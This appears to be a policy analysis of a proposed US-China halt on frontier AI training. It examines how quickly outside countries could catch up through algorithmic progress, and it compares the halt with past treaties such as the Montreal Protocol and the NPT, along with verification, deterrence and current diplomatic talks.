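Better training data also lets AI advance on less computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Its developers achieved this by removing duplicates and poor material from the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may explain more of the recent efficiency gains than methods do. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, but their designs do not look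 different enough to account for that.

A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power when people use it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the early ones did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. A training cap would not restrict this, because answering questions is inference, not training. But it needs chips, which an embargoed country would have to take from other work.

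Finally, a developer can use distillation to pass a stronger model's abilities to a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI also notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but does not give access to a higher one, a limit that matters a great deal under a ban.

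*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper estimates that if training compute had been fixed, better methods and data would still have added about 0.3 points a year, so progress would have slowed by a little under half. The range for that estimate is 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the slowdown could be between a tenth and four-fifths.

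### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of the usual estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of three each year. That estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the long first run that produces a base model. Ho and colleagues later estimated a factor of six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60, depending on how one averages the data.

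| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Models at the frontier, mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training, as a best guess |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 |

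Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

**C = k ln F + b**

Here *k* measures the benefit of extra compute and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The central estimates, 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, give a factor of about six. But the estimate of *k* rests on only twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Estimating *k* from the second generation alone would give a fourfold fall each year, and from Llama 3.1 alone a twentyfold fall.

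MIRI used a simpler method. For each level of capability, it identified the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far, then measured how quickly the requirement fell. A few unusual models can distort this estimate. At one level, the requirement appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. This was partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that level first with an enormous amount of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less, although no one had developed a tenfold improvement in training efficiency that week.

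A critic argued in the comments that such models accounted for the whole result. When MIRI's researcher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama, the result fell from about 60 times to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune new models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, their forecasts for the following year were similar. MIRI's researcher predicted a fall of about 20 times, and the critic predicted 13.

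*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also compares two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability would fall fortyfold in a year. The newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving. MIRI's researcher thinks running costs matter little for catastrophic risks, citing a paper in which language models produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each. Running costs matter more to a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy.

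The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models made by distillation, while MIRI included them. A company that follows another also knows that its goal is achievable and often roughly how to achieve it. MIRI's estimate is therefore a better guide, at least at first, for an outside developer trying to match the last American models made before a ban. Once the developer caught up, it would have nobody to copy, and the lower estimates would be more accurate.

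### The catch-up calculation

Suppose the leaders stop, and an outsider has 1/*R* of the compute they used for their last model. If the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor *g* each year, and the outsider's own compute changes by a factor *h* each year, the outsider draws level after

**t = ln R / ln(g × h) years**

An *R* of 10 is plausible for a large outside project. If one developer had all of India's estimated 270,000 H100-equivalents and used a quarter of them for a 90-day training run, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of a frontier run at 2 × 10²⁷. No Indian company controls close to that many chips, so *R* would be nearer 100 for most developers.

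The table gives the catch-up time in years. The third column roughly represents a country that can still buy chips, and the fourth an embargoed country that loses a fifth of its chips each year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed, *g* | A tenth of the compute, constant | A tenth, doubling yearly | A tenth, shrinking by a fifth yearly | A hundredth, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
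| 6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

An embargo delays the outsider less when methods improve faster. If efficiency tripled every year, losing a fifth of its chips annually instead of doubling them would delay the outsider by about 16 months. If efficiency grew sixtyfold a year, the delay would be less than two months. An embargo could hold the outsider off indefinitely only if *g* × *h* were 1 or less, which in this example means efficiency growth of no more than 25 per cent a year.

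The training cap would also become less effective over time in the countries that joined. A frontier run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP uses 2,000 times as much computation as MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ allows. If research continued as before and made training three times as efficient each year, a legal run would match today's frontier after about seven years. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would take about four.

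To prevent that, governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling. MIRI's draft lets the agreement's technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council objects. But after four years of sixfold annual progress, the ceiling would have to be about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 chip could perform in about three weeks. Inspectors can count chips in data centres but could hardly watch every chip, so the draft also restricts research.

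### Whether progress would continue at the same rate

The catch-up times assume that *g* stays the same after the leaders stop. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At the smallest scale, the combined effect of all the changes they tested was to reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

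One of those changes was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 350 at the scale of 2023. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data together made up 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

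If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looks like a series of new inventions came from applying a few old ideas with more and more compute. A limit on compute would then also slow the measured improvement in methods, and they write that regulatory limits "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

They also show that past rates of improvement can mislead, because they depend on the design used for comparison. A series of ever larger models with the same modern design becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. An outsider that already uses the modern design needs to improve on it, and a high rate measured against LSTMs does not mean that such improvements will come.

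This evidence has weaknesses. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying the results to large models requires a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* checked data on past models for gains that grow with scale and found the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or reasoning methods themselves. Epoch AI observes that models have recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The improvement between the Qwen models that MIRI compared is also hard to attribute to scale, since the later model used less compute.

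Algorithmic research seems to need surprisingly little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the original papers behind 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the innovations could have been developed on eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such research dramatically, and that export controls probably will not slow it in rival states either.

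Barnett works at MIRI, but the finding is in tension with MIRI's claim that a state short of compute would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage. However, Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The computing requirements are also growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, which would be beyond many university laboratories but not a government with a modern data centre.

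Barnett measured the computing power needed to discover a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the method's benefit at different scales, so both could be right. The Transformer took little computing power to invent and became far more valuable in large models. It is hard to predict which other methods will do the same. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If the United States and China banned large runs, researchers in other countries would lose most of the tests that show which ideas work at large scale. They could run some themselves, but each would take a large share of their chips.

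AI might make up for part of this by helping with research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take for AI to keep speeding up its own development without more compute or human staff. An embargoed developer would be in a similar position. In their model, better AI helps researchers find better methods, but each discovery can also make the next one harder. Progress can keep accelerating only if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Below that threshold, progress slows unless somebody adds compute or people. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, but the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

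The next table shows how much a slowdown would change the time an outsider with a tenth of the frontier's compute needs to catch up. The third column assumes, for illustration, that the growth rate of efficiency halves each time efficiency quadruples. The last column uses Gan's example, in which a follower owed four-fifths of its progress to the leader, and assumes that only the remaining fifth continues.

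| Yearly fall in compute needed at the start | Rate stays constant | Rate fades | Only a fifth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.9 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 20 times | 0.8 years | 1.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |

A developer with a hundredth of the compute would take twice as long if the rate of progress stayed constant or if only a fifth of it continued, and about four times as long if the rate faded. The longest wait is 21 years. A halt in both leading countries could therefore cause a much longer delay than the usual estimates imply, but the delay would reach the decades MIRI wants only under the most favourable assumptions. A real developer outside the halt would also start with a backlog of published ideas to try, so progress would probably stay fast for a while before it slowed.

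### What outsiders would inherit and lose

Developers outside the ban would still have every open-weight model already published. Most of the strongest come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Starting from these models lets developers skip the part of the work that takes the most computing power. MIRI's post gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. About 1,200 H100s could do that in 90 days, but anyone with far fewer chips can download the model and train it further. Single improvements in post-training have often raised performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, according to estimates collected by Epoch AI.

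If only the United States stopped, Chinese companies could keep publishing new models, and every other country would get stronger models without having to train them. A joint ban would end that supply. Companies such as Mistral in France could still release new models, but they have trained theirs with much less compute. China's participation would therefore halt work in its own data centres and also deprive many developers elsewhere of new models to build on.

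Open models are already somewhat behind the best closed ones. If the gap is about seven months, as Finke assumes it is between American and Chinese models, an outsider would need longer than that to close it after a halt, because the leaders advanced through both growing compute and better methods. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, seven months of progress is equivalent to about 4.3 times as much compute. An outsider that could match the Chinese developers' compute, but not increase it, would need about 16 months to make up that difference through efficiency gains alone. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year, it would need about a year.

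Developers outside the agreement could catch up sooner through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The MIRI draft lets companies continue to run their existing models, so outsiders could distil them unless members restricted access. That would help outsiders approach the level of those models, but they would have no stronger model to learn from if they tried to go further.

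An open-weight model also reveals less than one might expect about how it was trained. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 and published it as open source for only four. The most advanced companies no longer disclose the size of their data sets or how long they train their models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that such secrecy could slow smaller developers substantially, though they would still eventually catch up if some progress was shared. Secrecy before a ban would make the ban more effective, because outsiders would have to rediscover what the leaders already knew.

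### Researchers who move and laboratories already abroad

Some of that unpublished knowledge is in people's heads. Suppose an engineer who leaves an American company knows a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of five. If progress reduces the compute needed threefold each year, the new employer would save about 18 months of research. If the reduction is sixfold, it would save about 11 months. Former staff of the leading companies become more valuable the more secretive those companies have been. MIRI's draft would forbid members' researchers to help banned projects abroad, but much of the benefit could come from a few conversations soon after a researcher moves.

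The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including a drop of 80 per cent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. The country still has more of them than any other, so many could leave under a ban. Switzerland and Singapore have the most relative to their populations. However, a country with skilled people but few chips might gain less from new arrivals than one with idle data centres, because the newcomers would have to share the same hardware.

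Other experts would not need to move. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. A ban that followed American companies abroad would cover its work, but British staff could resign and join a British firm, and only British law could then stop them. National tallies of AI models are a poor guide to how much expertise Britain has. In Stanford HAI's figures, which come from Epoch AI, Britain had one notable model in 2025, and South Korea, which came third among countries, had five. The tally by organisation counts DeepMind's research under Google, which had twelve.

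### Training across many sites

Countries outside the ban have many chips but few very large clusters, so a developer there might try to train one model across several data centres. The obstacle is communication, because chips in ordinary training combine their results after every step. If a 90-day run had 50,000 steps, each would last about two and a half minutes. Sending a trillion-parameter model between sites over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 13 minutes. Doing so after every step would stretch the run to about a year and a half.

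Newer methods reduce this burden by letting each site work alone for many steps before sharing its results. With one exchange every hundred steps, the delay in the same example falls to about 5 per cent. However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the run may need more computation to reach the same quality. Barnett cites a method called DiLoCo and the model INTELLECT-1 as examples, and warns that progress in this area "could significantly challenge" limits on large training runs. He leaves the question of how much compute researchers need to develop such methods for future work.

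Very small sites would still be of little use for training the largest models. In the simplest arrangement, each site must hold a full copy of the model. A trillion parameters and the other values stored during training take up roughly 16 terabytes, the memory of about 200 H100s. Pooling ordinary commercial data centres is more realistic. Sixteen of them with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would have the 160,000 needed to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If a third of the work were wasted, the run would take about four and a half months. All the owners would have to stop serving other customers for that long.

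## Whether other countries would join, stay out or be stopped

A country outside the ban could keep improving its models for years with the chips it already has. How many countries would do so depends on what they gain by staying out and how the ban's founding members respond.

### Leaving the cost to others

A ban would make every country safer, including those that don't join, but only members would give up the banned activity. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can make countries keep their promises, so a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving, and it grows only if outsiders would do better by joining.

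A simple version of his model shows why such treaties tend to stay small. Suppose that each country that obeys a treaty gives up 10 units of benefit and provides 4 to every country in the world, itself included. A country that obeys alone ends up 6 worse off. If three obey, each receives 12 and ends up 2 better off. Each has a reason to stay, because if one left, the other two would receive only 8 each, less than the 10 they give up, and would stop too. A fourth country would give up 10 to add only 4 to its own benefit, so it stays out and still receives the 12. The treaty therefore stops growing at three members, even though in a world of a hundred countries, universal membership would leave each 390 better off than having no treaty.

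The United States and China resemble the three members. If either left a joint ban, the other would probably start building again, so each has a reason to stay for as long as it values the ban. Brazil or Finland could stay out without ending the ban. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks of AI better. In Barrett's model, understanding the risks isn't enough, because a government can believe in the danger and still rely on other countries to stop building.

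In the model, each new member adds the same amount of safety. That is roughly true of harms that grow with the total amount of AI, but not if a single reckless project could be catastrophic, because the last country to hold out could then undo everyone else's work. Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) discusses a similar case, smallpox, which had to disappear from every country before any could stop vaccinating. In such cases, the last holdout has a strong reason to join if it believes in the danger, but it can also demand a lot in return. Rich countries helped poor ones pay for vaccination because they needed the campaign to succeed everywhere.

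### What penalties and rewards change

Barrett also showed that trade penalties can make staying out worse than joining. A country outside the ban, for example, might rent its data centres to foreign developers for training that the ban forbids. The table gives invented values for this case in billions of dollars a year. Without new chips, the host's earnings and its own share of the danger from the training both halve.

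| | Joins | Stays out, no penalty | Stays out, no new chips | Stays out, no new chips or market access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from hosting | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Its share of the danger | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cost of inspections | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost exports | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The host would stay out if it faced no penalty or lost only its chip supply, because its existing chips would still earn money. It would be better off joining if staying out also meant losing its export markets. A government that saw no danger would be indifferent, since it would lose 0.5 whether it joined or stayed out.

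The penalty also depends on how much of the world imposes it. If members bought only half of the host's exports, the host would lose 1 instead of 2 and would stay out. Members would have to make up more than three-quarters of its export market to persuade it to join. The United States and China together produce a little over two-fifths of the world's output, and adding the European Union brings the total to about three-fifths. If the host's exports were spread in the same proportions, even all three together would buy too little to persuade it. Penalties are weak while membership is small and grow stronger as more countries join, which creates a tipping point.

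Rewards would make that point easier to reach. If members gave the host benefits worth $1 billion a year for joining, then rather than three-quarters of its market, they would need to control a quarter, which the two founders could do alone.

The most obvious reward for joining is access to chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries whose AI rules meet an international agency's standards could import advanced chips. The founders of a training cap could make a similar offer, because members could use the chips to run existing models. Under a data-centre moratorium, members would have nowhere to install the chips, so the founders would have to offer something else, such as money or access to models running in existing data centres.

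Penalties must also cost members little enough that they would carry them out. If cutting off the host country would cost them $1 billion in trade, and they thought the training exposed them to much greater harm, the threat would be believable. It would be much less believable against a key supplier such as Taiwan or the Netherlands.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, began with partial membership and now covers the whole world. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987, but it could not take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had ratified it. That rule protected the first members from bearing the cost alone. When the protocol took effect in January 1989, its members accounted for about four-fifths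 of consumption. The United States and China have a similar share of AI compute, 82 per cent.

The treaty barred members from importing the chemicals from non-members from 1990 and from exporting to them from 1993. Members also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out risked losing its supply of coolants and its customers. China and India held out until richer members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer ones switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The fund, the trade rules and the arrival of substitutes all encouraged countries to join, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

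An AI ban could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rules on inputs, which might work even better for AI because fewer companies make advanced chips than made CFCs. It could also copy the protocol's fund to help developing countries comply, and its rule that delays the start until enough countries have ratified.

Other advantages of the Montreal Protocol would not carry over to an AI ban. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and the US government estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans by far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. A country that gives up frontier training has no equivalent substitute to buy, and few governments now think they would benefit on balance from stopping alone.

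Trade rules on finished products would also be harder to apply to AI than to CFCs. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was impractical. Most products made with AI raise the same problem, because an inspector cannot tell from a piece of software or an engineering drawing which model helped to produce it.

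Distant instruments can also detect violations of the ozone treaty by measuring banned gases in the air, but a secret training run releases nothing that they could identify in this way. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and measurements in South Korea and Japan helped to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China was a member of the treaty and had reported that it no longer produced the gas.

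### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has about 190 members, but a few countries built weapons anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 and Pakistan carried out its own in 1998, while Israel is widely believed to have had weapons since before the treaty opened for signature. North Korea joined, gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw, and reversed the decision before it took effect. It left in 2003, blaming hostile American policy, and tested a weapon three years later. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, no other member has used the withdrawal clause, and many governments still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal.

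President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. An AI ban with a similar record would greatly reduce the number of frontier projects, but four governments would still have succeeded outside the rules, which would be a failure for anyone who fears even one superintelligent system.

India's experience also suggests that penalties can fade. After its 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales of nuclear technology. In 2008 the United States, which wanted closer relations with India, persuaded the group to exempt India from its main restriction, even though India had not joined the NPT or given up its weapons. A country that waited out an AI embargo might hope for the same treatment, especially if one of the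 founders needed its help against a rival.

Supply controls should be easier to apply to AI chips than to nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But he assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and says that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for his proposals. A finished model is also much easier to pass on than a bomb, since one government could send another a copy over the internet.

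The political bargain would also differ from the NPT's, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and promised the others help with civilian nuclear power. A joint ban would bind the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, which should make it look fairer to other countries. But the two would also have to give up more than the five nuclear powers did, so they would be more tempted to leave.

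A large membership can make a treaty look more effective than it is. Finke notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, and that Boris Yeltsin admitted it had been violated. Members of the Paris Agreement on climate change had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September. None of the 95 countries that have signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright has any.

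### Finding a site that a government wants to hide

If a country refused to join, the founding countries would first have to find out what it was doing. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence, public information, inspections and whistleblowers. A country that hadn't joined could refuse inspections, and the founders would then have to rely on methods that work from a distance.

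Satellites can photograph a large site during construction, including its substations, power lines and cooling equipment. Once it is running, infrared cameras can help detect it, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Trade records can show purchases of chips, transformers and generators, though smugglers falsify them. Each of these clues has innocent explanations, since an aluminium smelter also uses a lot of power and an ordinary cloud data centre looks much like one used for training. Someone inside the project may be the only person who can reveal what the chips are used for.

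Smaller clusters leave fainter evidence. The table's power figures use OpenAI's ratio of about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and its times assume the fast 8-bit arithmetic used earlier. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of whether governments could find a cluster of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Could governments find it? |
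|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110 MW | 3 hours | 2 months | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 11 MW | 28 hours | 19 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.1 MW | 12 days | 16 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 160 years | Quite difficult |

A small cluster is hard to find, but it would have to stay hidden for decades to finish a large run. Suppose intelligence services had a 60 per cent chance each year of finding a site with 10,000 chips. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 19 months there and would have less than a one-in-four chance of escaping discovery. Suppose instead they had a 20 per cent chance each year of finding 1,000 chips. A developer that spent six months assembling them and twelve days on a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would finish undetected about nine times in ten. These probabilities are guesses, but they show why a high cap is much easier to enforce abroad than a low one. Better algorithms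 would let developers do dangerous work with less computing power.

The nuclear record suggests that intelligence services find large secret sites, but not always quickly. The United States, Britain and France revealed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, after years of construction but before it was operating, which left time to respond. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, so a similar delay could let a country outside the ban finish both the data centre and the training run.

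### The case that threats would deter

Once the founding countries detected a banned project, they could start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then move to sabotage and finally to military strikes. The MIRI draft allows all of these. The threat alone might be enough to stop the project if the outside government believed it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, and that those rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded, so no state could safely make the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

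Their sequence of responses begins with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs. Open attacks on data centres or their power supplies come next, and missile strikes are a last resort. A large data centre is a good target because it is expensive, immobile and dependent on outside power. The three writers recommend that governments explain the sequence to each other in advance and keep data centres away from cities, so that an attack on a data centre would be less likely to start a wider war.

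Their argument is mainly about rivalry between great powers, but a joint ban would strengthen it in one respect. If the United States and China had both promised to stop an outside country, it could not turn to either for protection, and neither would need to fear that the other would defend it. Such a defence is the most obvious way for a strike on that country to grow into a war between the two powers.

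Such a threat might deter a company hoping for ordinary profits, particularly if it couldn't insure the site, but probably not a government that expected AI to make it the most powerful in the world. On a rough calculation, a site with 160,000 H100s would contain about $5 billion of chips. If the founders had an 80 per cent chance of finding it and a 50 per cent chance of destroying it once found, the owner could expect to lose about $2 billion.

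MIRI's researchers similarly think deterrence would fail because too many powerful people are captivated by the prospect of winning the AI race. They think a coalition would have to make frontier AI development impossible, not merely dangerous. They compare this to a war effort, though they expect it to cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak took more than 40 per cent of American output.

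### The case that threats would fail or escalate

A threat of force needs a clear trigger, but AI development has no obvious one because it moves in small steps, such as building a data centre, buying chips or training a slightly larger model. A treaty could set the trigger at a certain number of FLOP, but an outside government wouldn't have agreed to that number and might not believe that anyone would start a war over it. The treaty's founders would also have to act on uncertain evidence, and could destroy a data centre that was only running a hospital's chatbot.

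Destroying a data centre may not end an AI project. An embargoed country would struggle to replace the chips, but staff could keep copies of the code and the partly trained model elsewhere. Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then began a larger and more secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack on a data centre might likewise persuade a government that had treated AI as a business to run it as a military programme at hidden, scattered sites.

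Threats of force would be least believable against many of the countries best able to defy the ban. Seven countries besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Britain, France and India also have many of the engineers a large AI project needs. Several other capable countries, including Japan, South Korea and Germany, are American allies. The United States would be very unlikely to bomb a country it has promised to defend, and if it did, its other allies would begin to doubt its promises to them.

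Allies are easier to influence by other means. They trade heavily with the United States, share intelligence with it and often depend on its military protection. US officials can usually find out roughly what an ally's largest companies are building. The hardest case is a nuclear-armed country with little trade to lose. North Korea fits that description but has few chips. Russia has more engineers and is already under heavy Western sanctions, so new sanctions would add less pressure. Its trade with China has grown since those sanctions began, which makes China's cooperation especially valuable.

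### How quickly a founder could leave

The founders might withdraw if an outsider seemed about to overtake them. Finke's proposal would let a member leave by giving four months' notice and explaining the extraordinary events behind its decision. The agreement would last five years and could be extended by two.

Finke's four-month notice period matches the fastest construction time so far, so a member that gave notice when an outsider began to build would be free to resume before the outsider could start training. He assumes a legal limit of about what one American data centre contributes to a frontier run. A gigawatt-scale site would take longer, at least 12 months on current plans. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. Only about 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites had a notice period of four months or less.

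The timing works only if the member notices at once. Suppose an outsider builds for four months and trains for three, finishing its model in month seven. A member that discovers the site after two months and gives notice immediately is free to train in month six. With the same number of chips, it would finish in month nine, two months after the outsider. To finish at the same time, it would need three times as many chips, which would cut training to one month. The United States and China would have far more than that if they kept their data centres. With the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft, even a member with three times the chips would finish eight months behind.

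Finke's reasoning also depends on a high cap. At MIRI's much lower cap, an outsider could finish a training run above the limit within days on chips it already had, so no practical notice period would be short enough. MIRI would have the coalition stop the outsider rather than rejoin the race. Finke says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

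A short notice period also gives the other founder little warning. If the United States announced it was leaving, China would have four months to prepare and might start at once. Finke assumes that neither could disable the other's chips, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. He adds that reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still need to trade with the rest, and he is unsure that they will.

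The United States has left one arms treaty partly because of threats from countries outside it. In 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, after President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from protecting itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Either member of a two-country AI ban could make the same argument whenever a third country made progress in AI.

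Removing the withdrawal clause might not keep a determined member in. Finke points out that the law of treaties lets a country leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, and thinks a realistic chance of an outsider overtaking the members might qualify. If the agreement planned for this possibility, members could find it harder to leave on these grounds, because the change would no longer be unforeseen.

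### What the United States and China are discussing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not announced talks about limiting it. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said the two countries would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), these arrangements would not restrain AI development in either country and include no means of verification or enforcement.

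Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He did not mention limits on training or data centres.

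Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At the summit, Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

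Some analysts doubt that the talks will soon go much further. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Kendra Schaefer, a China analyst interviewed on the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

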